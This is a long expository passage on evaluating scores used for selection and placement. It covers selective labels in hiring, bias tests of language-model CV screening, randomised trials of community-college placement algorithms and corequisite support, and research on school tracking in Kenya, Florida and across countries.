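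When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". Ofqual and the Department for Education's *Decisions* of September 2023 later addressed the lack of evidence by giving schools a long-term arrangement for collecting it in case exams are ever cancelled again. Under Ofqual's *Guidance on collecting evidence of student performance to ensure resilience*, pupils should sit mock exams in exam conditions and schools should keep the papers, so that there is work by each pupil to mark if exams are cancelled. The arrangement was still in place in January 2026, when Ofqual (2026) presented it at a conference.

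### People whose outcomes nobody recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients on both sides of the cut-off because the hospital had records for all of them. An employer has no such records for the people it turned away. Suppose it hired 200 of 1,000 past applicants and uses them to test a model that predicts who will do the job well. The model is right about 170 of the 200, an accuracy of 85 per cent. Nobody knows how the other 800 would have done, so the model's accuracy for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 17 per cent, if it is wrong about all 800, to 97 per cent, if it is right about all of them.

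These selective labels can distort a model's predictions as well as its evaluation. Suppose 300 of the applicants had no experience. The recruiters hired only the 20 who impressed them at interview, and 18 of those did well. A model trained only on CVs and the outcomes of those hired will predict that 90 per cent of inexperienced applicants would succeed. A held-out test will appear to confirm this, because the inexperienced people in the test data also impressed the recruiters. If only 40 per cent of the other 280 would have done well, the model will predict 252 good employees among them when there are 112. College records have a similar gap, since they don't show how a student who started in a remedial course would have done in the college-level one.

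One remedy is to choose at random among applicants near the cut-off. If 80 applicants have scores close to it, the employer can hire 20 of them by lottery. If 12 do well, it can estimate that about 60 per cent of the 80 would have done well, with a 95 per cent margin of roughly 20 percentage points either way. This assumes that the winners accept the job and that managers treat them like anyone else. The lottery gives no information about applicants far below the cut-off, and the employer has to pay for its bad hires. In some settings, random selection is acceptable only for adding cases, as when a child-welfare agency could investigate a few low-scoring reports at random but could hardly ignore high-scoring ones at random.

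An employer can sometimes learn from past decisions instead, if some of its recruiters were stricter than others. Suppose each of two recruiters received 500 of the applications at random.

| | Applications | Hired | Did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict recruiter | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| Lenient recruiter | 500 | 150 | 100 |

The two piles of applications should be alike on average. If the lenient recruiter would have hired everyone the strict one would, then 60 of her extra 100 hires did well, which suggests that about 60 per cent of the next-best applicants the strict recruiter turned away would have succeeded. The employer can also use the model to choose 50 of the lenient recruiter's 150 hires. If 45 of those did well, the lenient recruiter and the model together did better than the strict recruiter, whose 50 hires included 40 who did well.

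*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. The method requires cases to reach decision makers more or less at random. To estimate how the extra hires would do, the employer must also assume that both recruiters rank applicants in much the same way. If the lenient recruiter looks for different qualities, her extra hires are not simply the strict recruiter's next choices. Neither recruiter's records contain anything about the 350 applicants the lenient recruiter rejected.

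The employer can also report bounds, meaning the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Without further assumptions, between 140 and 940 of the 1,000 applicants would have done well. If the employer assumes that the 800 people it rejected were on average no better than those it hired, at most 70 per cent of them would have succeeded, and the upper bound falls to 700. That assumption may be wrong if recruiters reject good people for bad reasons, and evaluators are often trying to find out whether they do. Wide bounds are still useful because they show how much a claim about the whole pool depends on assumptions.

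### Whether AI hiring scores measure what they claim

Selective labels make it hard to check a hiring score against job performance, but an employer can test, without hiring anyone, whether irrelevant changes affect the score. The personality-scoring systems in Zhao and Wei's review failed such a test because their results changed with the file format. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that a language model's judgement of a CV can also depend partly on which software the applicant used to write it. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose CVs came from the same model that judged them were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

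Test conditions also affect the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. An employer therefore needs to run the test with its own job description and instructions, because a supplier's result from a simpler test may not hold.

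Interview scores need similar checks. When software scores a transcript, the score depends on how well the speech was recognised, so an evaluator could have people with different accents read the same answers aloud and compare the scores. A score must also change when something relevant changes. Castleman and colleagues tested this with their pairs of CVs.

All these tests take the system's record of a person as given. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose checking the record against the person's description of herself. For example, a bank might ask loan applicants how long they have been in their current job. Someone who has just moved to a better job gets a low value, which may be misleading in her case even if the question predicts repayment well for most people. They compare the bank's record with a written self-description, which the bank uses only for this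 check, and look for missing or oversimplified information. They derived their categories of mismatch from 90 pairs of records and descriptions.

They also built a collection of 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions for testing software that looks for mismatches. The descriptions derive from a German credit dataset with records from the 1970s, so researchers can use them to compare detection methods but not to estimate how often banks misrepresent real applicants. Real people also describe themselves inaccurately. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Applicants for a loan or a job have at least as much reason to exaggerate. A mismatch is best treated as a reason to look at the case again, since either account could be wrong.

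### Good measurement and bad placement

A score can pass all these checks and still send people to the wrong place. The health systems that used the cost score assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from care management. A label based on illness is a better measure of need, but choosing patients by it relies on the same assumption. A very ill woman whose specialists already see her every week may gain less from the programme than a healthier man who keeps forgetting his medicine.

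## Testing whether people gain from where they are placed

To find out whether care management helps the patients a score selects, a hospital must compare them with similar patients outside the programme. American schools faced a demand for the same kind of comparison during a dispute over special classes in the 1970s and early 1980s.

### Special classes and IQ tests

Schools at that time put some children who did badly in class and on IQ tests into separate classes for the "educable mentally retarded", a diagnostic label that professionals have since abandoned. They placed minority children and boys in these classes at higher rates than other children. A panel of the National Research Council set out to explain why, and Samuel Messick was one of the three editors of its report, *Placing Children in Special Education* (1982).

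The panel soon decided that it first had to ask why unequal numbers were a problem. It concluded, in the chapter *New Approaches to Assessment and Instruction*, that they were not unjust in themselves, provided that schools had assessed the children validly and were teaching them well. The panel wanted schools to judge every decision by whether it improved the child's education. Before placing a child, staff would have to show that children with her label needed a distinctive kind of teaching, and that this teaching was likely to achieve something an ordinary class could not. They would then have to show that it worked, and review every year whether she still needed it. The three criteria of 1999 come from the panel's report.

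A child who learns to read in a special class has made progress, but she might have learned sooner with extra help in her old class. The panel therefore wanted teachers to try several approaches before referring anyone. In one district, psychologists observed struggling children and advised their teachers, and about 80 per cent of these children were never referred for special placement. The advice took 5 to 10 hours per child, compared with 16 to 20 hours for a placement referral. These figures suggest many referrals were avoidable, although they don't measure how much the children learned.

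The panel's approach also made it less important to settle what IQ tests measure. Jeffrey Travers, in *Testing in Educational Placement*, a paper for the panel, noted that most school psychologists defended the tests by pointing to how well they predicted success at school. IQ scores often correlated at 0.7 or more with later achievement tests, and at around 0.5 with school grades. But Travers observed that parents' income also predicts success at school, and nobody would call it a measure of a child's intelligence. He thought schools had to consider how a classification affected children as well as how accurate it was.

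A federal court had already considered the question in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a case that Black children in San Francisco brought over their placement in these classes. In 1979 Judge Robert Peckham barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in them without the court's approval. He accepted that an employer may reject an applicant because a test predicts poor performance, but he held that a school may not deny a child the chance to improve because of such a prediction alone. His distinction is close to the one between selection and placement. An appeals court upheld the ban in 1984.

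### When a score justifies sorting

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser had stated the underlying rule in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). A score is useful for placement only if people with different scores do better under different options. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect at each score x:

τ(x) = E[Y(A) − Y(B) | x].

Y(A) and Y(B) are the outcomes a student would have if she started in course A or course B, respectively. E is the average over all students with score x. Students with that score do better on average in A if τ(x) is positive and in B if it is negative. A cut-off should be set at the score where τ(x) changes sign.

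Suppose a student who starts in A has a 10 per cent chance of passing, plus 0.8 percentage points for every mark on the placement test. If she starts in B, her chance is 34 per cent plus 0.4 points for every mark. At 60 marks, her chance is 58 per cent in either course. At 40 marks, it is 42 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B, and at 80 marks, 74 per cent in A and 66 per cent in B. The college should therefore set its cut-off at 60. If each extra mark added as much in B as in A, one course would be better for everyone and no cut-off would be right.

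The same reasoning works with only two groups. A college has 500 high scorers and 500 low scorers. Of the high scorers, 80 per cent would pass if they started in A and 70 per cent if they started in B. The college can send the low scorers to B or put everyone in A.

| | Low scorers who would pass in A | Low scorers who would pass in B | Total passes if the college sorts | Total passes if everyone takes A |
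|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers do better in A | 45% | 35% | 400 + 175 = 575 | 400 + 225 = 625 |
| Low scorers do better in B | 30% | 45% | 400 + 225 = 625 | 400 + 150 = 550 |

Sorting reduces the number of passes by 50 if low scorers do better in A and increases it by 75 if they do better in B. The score predicts well in both cases, since 80 per cent of high scorers pass course A, compared with only 45 or 30 per cent of low scorers. The college can't tell from its own records which row applies, because once it sorts, those records cover low scorers only in B.

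The rule assumes that both courses have room for everyone and cost the same. If A had only 500 places, the college might reasonably give them to the students who would gain most, even if A were better for everyone. In the first row of the table, both groups gain 10 points from A, so filling the places by lottery would produce as many passes as filling them by the test.

Educational psychologists spent years looking for teaching methods that suit some pupils and not others, and called such patterns aptitude-treatment interactions. Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the research in *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977) and found many interactions, but none confirmed well enough to guide teaching directly. A college therefore has little reason to assume that its own cut-off separates students who benefit from different teaching.

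### The New York algorithm

The most detailed evidence on placement comes from the trial at seven New York community colleges. Bergman and colleagues built a separate model for each college and subject to estimate a student's chance of earning a C or better in her first college-level course. Each model was a weighted sum, usually of placement-test scores, high school grades, years since leaving school and type of diploma. Test scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 per cent in mathematics. High school grades explained roughly another 10 per cent in each subject, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

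Teachers at each college chose the cut-offs, using a spreadsheet that showed how many students each cut-off would admit to the college-level course and how many of those would probably pass. In a made-up example, the old test admits 40 per cent of students to college English, and 60 per cent of them pass. If the college admitted everyone whom the algorithm gave at least a 45 per cent chance of passing, it would admit 75 per cent of students, and 60 per cent of them would still pass. The teachers chose to keep pass rates steady, which generally meant admitting more students.

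From 2016 to 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 12,526 new students to be placed by either the old test or the algorithm. Neither the students nor their teachers knew which system had been used. The software recorded what both systems would have recommended, so the researchers could identify every student the two systems would have placed differently. In mathematics, the algorithm placed 5,224 students, moving 988 of them up to the college-level course and 491 down to a remedial one. In English, it placed 6,393 students, moving 3,136 up and 367 down.

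In the first term, the algorithm raised the share of students placed in college English by 32 percentage points, the share who enrolled in it by 14 points and the share who passed it by 7 points. In mathematics the increases were 6.6, 2.6 and 1.9 points. The effect shrinks from placement to passing because many students put off the course and some who take it fail. Over the whole follow-up, students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned about 0.6 more college credits, though the gain in college credits could be chance. The gain was clearer among those who entered in autumn 2016, at 1.7 credits after two and a half years. Students placed by the algorithm passed 63 per cent of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64 per cent under the old test.

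The algorithm changed some groups' placements more than others'. The share placed in college mathematics rose by 14 percentage points among women and by about 1 point among men. In English, the share rose by 39 points among Black students and 30 points among White students. In mathematics, it rose by 4 points among Hispanic students and 11 points among White students. Hispanic students had been slightly more likely than White students to be placed in college mathematics under the old test, but under the algorithm their share was about 5 points lower. Pass rates changed little in any group.

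At one college, the trial also largely overcame the problem of selective labels. For 99 per cent of its English students and 93 per cent of its mathematics students, at least one of the two systems would have chosen the college-level course. Since chance decided which system applied, the researchers could observe how nearly every kind of student did there. They then compared a model trained only on students whom the old test would have let in, as the usual records would require, with a model trained on the wider group. They scored each model by the average squared gap between the predicted chance of passing and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. In English, the restricted model's error was 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every student a 50 per cent chance. The other model's error was 0.23. In mathematics, the errors were almost equal, at 0.23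 and 0.22.

The same data allowed a fairer comparison between groups. Among students with the same result in college mathematics, Black students were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely than White students to be placed in the course under the old test. The algorithm reduced this difference to 6 or 7 points.

The algorithm cost the colleges $140 more per student than the old test, largely because staff had to type in high school records by hand. Students saved $150 each because they took fewer courses in total. Bergman and colleagues put the overall saving, including public money, at $240 per student.

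### Results after nine semesters

*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combined the New York data with a later trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, for a total of 29,999 students. The five colleges let students into the college-level course if they met any one of several thresholds, rather than using a weighted formula, so the rule could only move students up. The thresholds included a minimum high school grade average, which ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 depending on the college, and a good score on a questionnaire about motivation.

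The old and new systems would have sent 68 per cent of the students who took an English placement test to the same course, and 81 per cent of those who took one in mathematics. Only the remaining students can be used to test whether it matters where a student starts, because chance determined which course they were sent to. The table gives the share of these students who had passed their first college-level course in the subject nine semesters later.

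| System that favoured the college-level course | Subject | Students | Passed after remedial placement | Passed after college-level placement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system only | English | 6,411 | 37.1% | 44.7% | 7.6 points |
| New system only | Mathematics | 3,673 | 24.6% | 32.7% | 8.1 points |
| Old test only (New York) | English | 740 | 30.2% | 37.2% | 7.0 points |
| Old test only (New York) | Mathematics | 944 | 26.9% | 30.3% | 3.4 points |

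College-level placement had better results in every row, although the 3.4-point difference could be due to chance. Students whom the new system moved up also earned about two more college credits, over half of them in subjects other than English and mathematics. One likely reason is that many colleges bar students from other courses until they finish their remedial ones. Students who were moved up were also about 1.5 percentage points more likely to gain a qualification or transfer to a four-year college, though this difference could also be due to chance. Moving students down in English lowered the share who did either by 5.1 points, from 15.9 per cent, and this drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

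A shorter study would have exaggerated the benefit. Students in a remedial course can't pass the college-level course in the same term, so those who start in the college-level course are bound to be ahead at first. Kopko and Daniels followed the New York students term by term in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges* (2023), and found that those who moved up led by about 20 points after one term and about 9 points after nine. Litschwartz and her colleagues put the lasting gain in New York at only about 5 points, so it is more certain that students gained than how much they gained.

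Across all 29,999 students, the new systems had no detectable effect on passing, credits or qualifications. One reason is that about 21 per cent of the students were in the group that could move up in English, so their gain of 7.6 points averages only 1.6 points across all students, before subtracting the losses of those who moved down. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, Kopko, Daniels Sarica and Cullinan looked at the New York colleges alone and found a gain in English among all students that lasted through the ninth term. In mathematics, where teachers had set stricter cut-offs, the gain disappeared after the first term. The new system had little or no effect on the gaps in results between groups of students.

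Litschwartz and colleagues found no clear difference by sex, race or family income in how much students gained from moving up. But their data could reveal only differences of at least 6 to 15 points, so smaller ones may exist. They also report that students with high school averages below 3.0 gained at least as much as those above. That result needs checking, because their table shows remedial students with the higher averages passing college English less often than those with the lower averages (29.5 compared with 43.6 per cent). The two columns may be swapped. Either way, both groups passed English more often when they moved up.

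### Better prediction or wider access

Bergman and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm predicted better than the test. Students whom only the algorithm favoured passed 61 per cent of their college mathematics credits in the first term, and those whom only the test favoured passed 44 per cent. In English, the figures were 63 and 50 per cent. Litschwartz and colleagues agree that the new systems predicted better, but they attribute the gains to wider access. Kopko and Daniels reach the same conclusion because the students whom the algorithm moved down did worse with remedial teaching, when they should have done better if they had needed it.

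Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons. The 61 and 44 per cent come from two groups of students in the same course, so they show that the algorithm was better at estimating who would pass it. The nine-semester results compare two courses for the same kind of student, which is what τ(x) measures. On average, students gained from starting in the college-level course whether their chances were better or worse. These colleges therefore resemble the example college where everyone should take A, at least for the students on whom the two systems disagreed.

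Prediction may still have helped indirectly, because the teachers agreed to admit more students after seeing forecasts that pass rates would hold steady, and they might have refused without them. But lowering the cut-off on the old test might have done as much good without anyone entering school records. Litschwartz and her colleagues recommend that colleges consider this option, but neither trial tested it, because neither included a group of students placed that way.

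Bergman and colleagues also tried to estimate directly who gains from remedial teaching. They took the students on whom the two systems disagreed, 2,913 in mathematics and 6,829 in English, and used a causal forest, a method for finding groups of students with different treatment effects. They estimated that only 10 per cent of students would earn more credits by starting in remedial mathematics, and only 6 per cent in remedial English. The 10 per cent had better high school grades than the rest and better algebra scores, averaging 60 compared with 46. If this is right, a cut-off that places students with weak algebra in remedial mathematics results in mostly the wrong people being sent there. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because such estimates are noisy for small groups and the results had to be extrapolated from the disputed cases to everyone else.

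The main gap in this evidence concerns the students whom both systems placed at the same level. Both sent 15,333 students, or 62 per cent of those tested in mathematics, to a remedial course. These students had low test scores and grades, so they are the most likely to need remedial teaching, but neither trial gave any of them a random chance of starting in the college-level course. Litschwartz and her colleagues say they can't tell from their data what would be best for these students.

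### Support alongside the college-level course

Many colleges have since replaced separate remedial courses with corequisite support, so they must decide whether a student needs extra classes alongside the college-level course. In *Revealing Readiness*, Cullinan, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first randomised comparison of corequisite support with no support. Eight colleges introduced new placement rules in autumn 2024, and four of them changed enough students' placements and supplied enough data for analysis. The published results cover one semester.

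In English, the trial included 2,446 students whose placement depended on which rules applied. About 35 per cent of those referred to remedial help took the college course with support, compared with 14 per cent of those referred to the college course alone. The two groups passed college English at nearly the same rate, 28.2 and 28.8 per cent. Students referred to the course alone earned about half a college credit more, because they had room in their timetables for other courses.

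The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the three colleges in that analysis still sent many students to a separate course first. The trial therefore mostly compared the college-level course with the old kind of remedial teaching. The table converts the results to students per 1,000 referred.

| | Referred to the college-level course alone | Referred to remedial help |
|---|---|---|
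| Took college-level mathematics | 242 | 133 |
| Passed it | 110 | 91 |
| Took it without passing | 132 | 42 |
| Passed a separate remedial course | 68 | 139 |

Direct referral produced 19 more passes per 1,000 students, a difference that could be chance, and 90 more unsuccessful attempts. The pass rate among those who took the course fell from 68 to 46 per cent. The two rates cover different mixes of students, since most people in both groups took no mathematics that semester, but the referral caused the extra unsuccessful attempts. A failed course costs tuition and can lower a student's grade average. Some of the 139 who passed a remedial course will go on to pass college mathematics, as happened in New York. Cullinan and colleagues suggest that corequisite support might serve these students better than either option. MDRC's report on two Texas colleges also found a gain of 1.9 points in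 mathematics and none in English, but it adds little independent support because both colleges are in the pooled trial.

The new rules cost about $5 per student, nearly all of it for staff time in the first semester. The colleges where few placements changed had mostly swapped one self-reported measure for a similar one and applied the rules by hand.

A much larger study from Kentucky found a more favourable result for English support. Xu and Backes (2026), in *New Kentucky research complicates the corequisite course consensus in higher education*, used records of about 43,000 students who entered between 2019 and 2024 to compare those just above and just below the state's cut-offs. Students who just missed the upper English cut-off, and so had to take support, were about 5 percentage points more likely to pass college English within a year. The trial's result does not rule out a benefit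 of this size. Referral changed whether students took support for only about a fifth of the trial's English students, so a 5-point benefit to those students would produce a difference of only 1 point between the groups, well within the margin of error.

Corequisite support did not help Kentucky students pass college algebra. It raised passes in courses such as applied statistics by 2 points, but this seems to be mainly because students switched to them from algebra. Kentucky required the lowest scorers to take a separate course before the supported one. This reduced enrolment in college English by 6 points in the first year and did not improve results in algebra.

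Earlier studies disagree even more. Xu and Backes cite a Tennessee study in which support made students 16 percentage points less likely to pass college algebra, and a Texas study in which it made them 12 percentage points more likely to pass college mathematics. The Texas study did not separate algebra from less demanding courses, so part of its gain may come from students switching to easier courses.

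Some evidence also suggests that the lowest scorers respond differently. The Mathematical Association of America's *Supporting Students Across Readiness Levels in Corequisite Models* describes a reform after which these students' later results got worse. Average grades in college mathematics also fell among students below the readiness threshold, partly because very few of them had reached those courses before. A college that replaces its remedial course needs to check its cut-off again, even if the test is unchanged, because τ(x) now compares the college-level course with whatever replaced the remedial one.

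### What trials and cut-off comparisons can show

A trial of two placement rules measures the effect of a referral, which students or staff may ignore. In the corequisite trial of autumn 2024, some advisers used the old placement materials or overrode the new rules, for example by placing students in a higher course if they had good grades in English and mathematics but a low overall average.

A trial can also fail to show what would happen if a college moved everyone. In New York, teachers noticed no change in the make-up of their classes and did not alter their teaching. If all the students who could move up had done so, teachers might have slowed down or changed their methods, and the results could have been better or worse.

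A cut-off comparison uses a rule that is already in force for everyone, so it includes such effects. It can also draw on years of existing records. But it covers only students near the cut-off, so a finding of no effect is easy to misread. In the example with a cut-off of 60 marks, a student at the cut-off has a 58 per cent chance of passing in either course, so the comparison would correctly find no difference. Yet course B raises the chance of passing by 8 percentage points for a student with 40 marks. Bergman and colleagues note that several cut-off studies have found no benefit from remedial courses for students near the cut-off. Those results could mean that the courses don't help anyone, or that they help students with lower marks and the cut-off is well chosen.

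To tell these apart, a college has to learn how the effect changes with the score. The most direct way is to assign students to the two courses at random at every score, including the lowest. With pass rates of around 40 per cent, a trial needs about 3,000 students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and about 12,000 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between high and low scorers.

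Few colleges admit that many students in a year, but a college can lower its cut-off in steps and repeat the cut-off comparison each time. As long as students at the cut-off do better in the college-level course, the cut-off is too high and the college can lower it again. It should stop when the advantage disappears, which may never happen.

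## What research on school tracking found

A college that lowers its cut-off in steps can find out where to divide its students between two existing courses, but not whether to divide them at all, because sorting also changes the courses. Teachers adapt to their students, and students get different classmates. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from tracking, the practice of teaching pupils in separate classes, courses or schools according to measured attainment.

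### How tracking can change what pupils learn

The main argument for tracking is that when pupils are at a similar level, a teacher can set a pace that suits most of the class. If some pupils can't yet subtract and others are ready for long division, a lesson aimed at one group won't suit the other. Classmates also affect each other directly, by helping or distracting, and tracking gives the strongest pupils the strongest classmates.

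Other effects depend on how schools treat each track. Low tracks may get less experienced teachers and a thinner curriculum. Teachers may expect little of low-track pupils, who may then expect little of themselves. A placement can also determine which courses a pupil can take years later. In American schools, advanced mathematics in sixth grade leads to Algebra I in eighth grade. That leads to courses such as calculus, according to The Hechinger Report's *How Texas plans to make access to advanced math more equitable*. Schwartz (2024) reports that pupils who haven't passed Algebra I by ninth grade are unlikely to reach college-preparatory mathematics because they have too many courses left to fit into four years of high school.

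A more accurate placement score can improve only some of the effects of tracking. It groups pupils of similar attainment, which helps with the pace of teaching, and it can stop a well-prepared pupil from losing access to later courses by mistake. It can't give the low track a better teacher or add algebra to a course without it, so if the low track is bad for everyone in it, a more accurate score only changes which pupils are harmed.

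### What low tracks were taught

*Keeping Track* (1985), by the educational researcher Jeannie Oakes, is the best-known account of low-track teaching. She compared 297 English and mathematics classes at 25 American secondary schools. High-track English classes read literature and wrote essays, while low-track classes did workbook exercises and practised filling in forms. Low-track mathematics classes concentrated on basic arithmetic. Low-track pupils therefore had little chance to learn what they needed to move up.

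The National Research Council similarly found, in its 1999 report on high-stakes tests, that low-track classes typically taught only basic skills, with low expectations and the least-qualified teachers, and that their pupils would be better off elsewhere. It wanted schools to abolish such classes but did not object to all sorting. Grouping pupils by proficiency in a foreign language, for example, might help them. The Council judged a tracking test by how accurately it predicts what a pupil would gain from each available option.

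The evidence on what low tracks taught was stronger than the evidence on how much harm they did, because pupils in different tracks also differ in ways that school records miss. Julian Betts and Jamie Shkolnik reviewed the early research in 1999 and judged that it had relied largely on invalid comparisons to conclude that tracking helps strong pupils and hurts weak ones. They then compared similar pupils at schools with and without tracking. Weak pupils neither gained nor lost from tracking, strong pupils gained, and some evidence suggested that those in the middle lost.

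This result is consistent with Oakes's findings. A weak pupil might learn more in her school's high track than in its low track, yet still learn as much in the low track as she would at a school without tracking.

### A trial of tracking in Kenya

To measure how tracking affects a whole school, researchers need to compare similar schools that do and don't sort their pupils. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2010), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, made this comparison in western Kenya. In 2005, 121 primary schools with a single first-grade class received money for a second teacher and split the class in two. In 60 randomly chosen schools, the higher-scoring half of the pupils formed one class and the lower-scoring half the other. The other 61 schools divided their pupils at random. The new teacher was also assigned to one of the two classes at random, so neither track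 had better teachers on average.

After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Adjusting for earlier scores and other differences raised the estimate to 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Pupils in the upper half gained 0.19 and those in the lower half gained 0.16. A year after the experiment ended, when nearly all pupils were back in mixed classes, those from the tracking schools were still 0.16 ahead.

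Duflo and her colleagues think tracking changed the level at which teachers taught. Kenyan teachers' incentives depend mainly on a national exam at the end of eighth grade, and many pupils drop out before taking it. Teachers of mixed classes therefore have reason to aim at the strongest pupils. A teacher with only lower-scoring pupils has to start from what those pupils know. In mathematics, the lower half gained most on the easiest questions and the upper half on harder ones, which fits this account. But any successful programme might have produced the same pattern, as Duflo and her colleagues admit, and nobody recorded what the teachers taught.

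Tracking also led teachers to work more on average. On unannounced visits, researchers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to find a teacher in class and teaching at a tracking school than at a school without tracking. Among permanent civil-service teachers, however, only those assigned the higher-scoring class worked more. Whether tracking helped lower-scoring pupils also depended on who taught them. Those assigned to a civil-service teacher gained nothing, and the gains came from classes with the new teachers, who were on short contracts and had to earn their renewal.

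### Separate classes for high achievers in Florida

A large school district in Florida sorted far fewer pupils. From 2004, it required a separate class in any school with at least one gifted child in fourth or fifth grade. Gifted status required an IQ of 130, or 116 for children who were learning English or came from low-income families, so a typical school had only five or six gifted children in a grade. Since the class had to be normal size, schools filled the remaining seats with the other pupils who had scored highest on the previous year's state tests.

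Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?*, compared the pupils who ranked just high enough for a seat with those who just missed one. Pupils who got in because of their rank gained about 0.3 standard deviations in reading and mathematics. The gain was about 0.5 for Black and Hispanic pupils and lasted until at least sixth grade. White pupils showed no clear gain.

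The separate classes used the same textbooks and state curriculum as ordinary classes, though teachers could go faster and add material. Teachers in the separate classes had no better record of raising scores. Pupils there had much stronger classmates, but measured differences in teachers and classmates explained only about a tenth of the gain among Black and Hispanic pupils. White pupils had a similar change of classmates and did not benefit. Card and Giuliano suggest that low expectations and pressure from other children had held back able Black and Hispanic pupils in ordinary classes. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the gain itself.

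The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if the pupils left behind did worse once the top scorers had gone. To check, Card and Giuliano compared year groups that had between one and four gifted children with year groups that had none and therefore no separate class. Pupils ranked 25th to 44th, who would usually stay in an ordinary class either way, did about equally well in both kinds of year group. Pupils in the top 20 did better where there was a separate class. But only about a fifth of pupils left the ordinary classes at a typical school, so the effects on those left behind might be larger in a district that sorted everyone.

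### Why results at a cut-off can't settle whether to sort

Card and Giuliano needed this check because the jump in results at a cut-off is the difference between two effects:

jump = a − b.

Here a is the sorting system's effect on pupils just above the cut-off, and b is its effect on pupils just below it, both compared with a school that does not sort. The invented figures below, in standard deviations, show that very different systems can produce the same jump.

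| | Effect just above the cut-off (a) | Effect just below (b) | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the upper class gains | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both classes gain | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both classes lose | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

A school in the last row that measured only the jump might add seats to the upper-track class, even though everyone near the cut-off would do better if the school stopped sorting students.

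In Florida b was close to zero, so the jump was a fair estimate of the new class's effect on those who got in. In Kenya a and b were both positive and about the same size, and there was no detectable jump, even though pupils just above the middle had classmates whose earlier scores were 1.6 standard deviations higher than those of the classmates of pupils just below. An evaluator with only this comparison might have concluded that tracking made no difference, although pupils in the middle had gained from it as much as anyone. Duflo and her colleagues suggest that the upper class gave these pupils stronger classmates and a harder-working teacher, but lessons further above their level.

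Even reliable values for a and b would describe only pupils near the cut-off, and a large change in the cut-off would alter the teaching and the mix of pupils in both classes. To learn whether to sort pupils at all, a school system has to compare whole schools or year groups that sort with ones that don't, and test all their pupils.

### Countries that sort early

Some countries send children to different types of school from the age of 10, while others keep them together until 15 or later. These countries also differ in other ways, so comparing only their results at 15 would not isolate the effect of tracking. In *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, Hanushek and Wößmann (2005) therefore started with fourth-grade tests, taken before any country had separated its pupils. They then examined whether the spread of scores grew more by the age of 14 or 15 in countries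 that separated pupils during those years. They had eight pairs of tests, each covering 18 to 26 countries.

In the most recent reading comparison, the spread of scores grew relative to the international average in eight of the nine early-tracking countries and shrank in seven of the nine others. Early tracking was estimated to increase inequality in seven of the eight pairs, though only four of these results were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The effect on average scores was less consistent. Early tracking was associated with clearly lower reading scores, but with clearly higher science scores in one comparison. Because there were so few countries, and the pairs shared many of them, the evidence that early tracking increases inequality is only moderately strong, and the evidence on averages is weak. There was little sign that early tracking brought countries any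 benefit to offset the extra inequality.

Here "tracking" means placing pupils in separate schools. The United States counts as a country without early tracking, although the National Research Council reports that average attainment differs far more between classes within the same school there than in most other countries. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about sorting pupils within a school.

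Countries that change their system provide another kind of evidence. In the 1970s Finland stopped sending pupils to separate schools at age 11 and kept them in a common school until 16, introducing the change one region at a time. Tuomas Pekkarinen, Roope Uusitalo and Sari Kerr found that the reform improved the results of pupils from weaker backgrounds, which supports the cross-country finding on inequality. Such reforms also change curricula and teachers, so mixing pupils may not explain the whole gain.

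### Moving more pupils into harder courses

Recent American research has mostly concerned who takes algebra, and when. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Californian high-school district. The district had sorted ninth-graders who were at or below grade level into a remedial course, algebra with extra lesson time, or ordinary algebra. The trial instead assigned some of these pupils to mixed algebra classes, whose teachers received training and more planning time. Pupils who would otherwise have taken the remedial course gained, and the reform raised eleventh-grade mathematics scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Attendance also improved, and more pupils stayed in the district.

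The trial tested the new classes and the teacher support as a package, so it can't show what either would do alone. Earlier reforms suggest the support matters. Dee and Huffaker cite several studies in which moving pupils into algebra early helped well-prepared pupils but harmed weaker ones. In Chicago, extra lesson time seems to have protected weaker pupils from that harm.

The Californian reform did not lower the results of the other pupils in the mixed classes, but for those already at grade level, their classmates' prior attainment had hardly changed. The one-third of ninth-graders who were above grade level stayed in geometry or higher courses and were not in the trial. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen to strong pupils if many weak ones joined their class.

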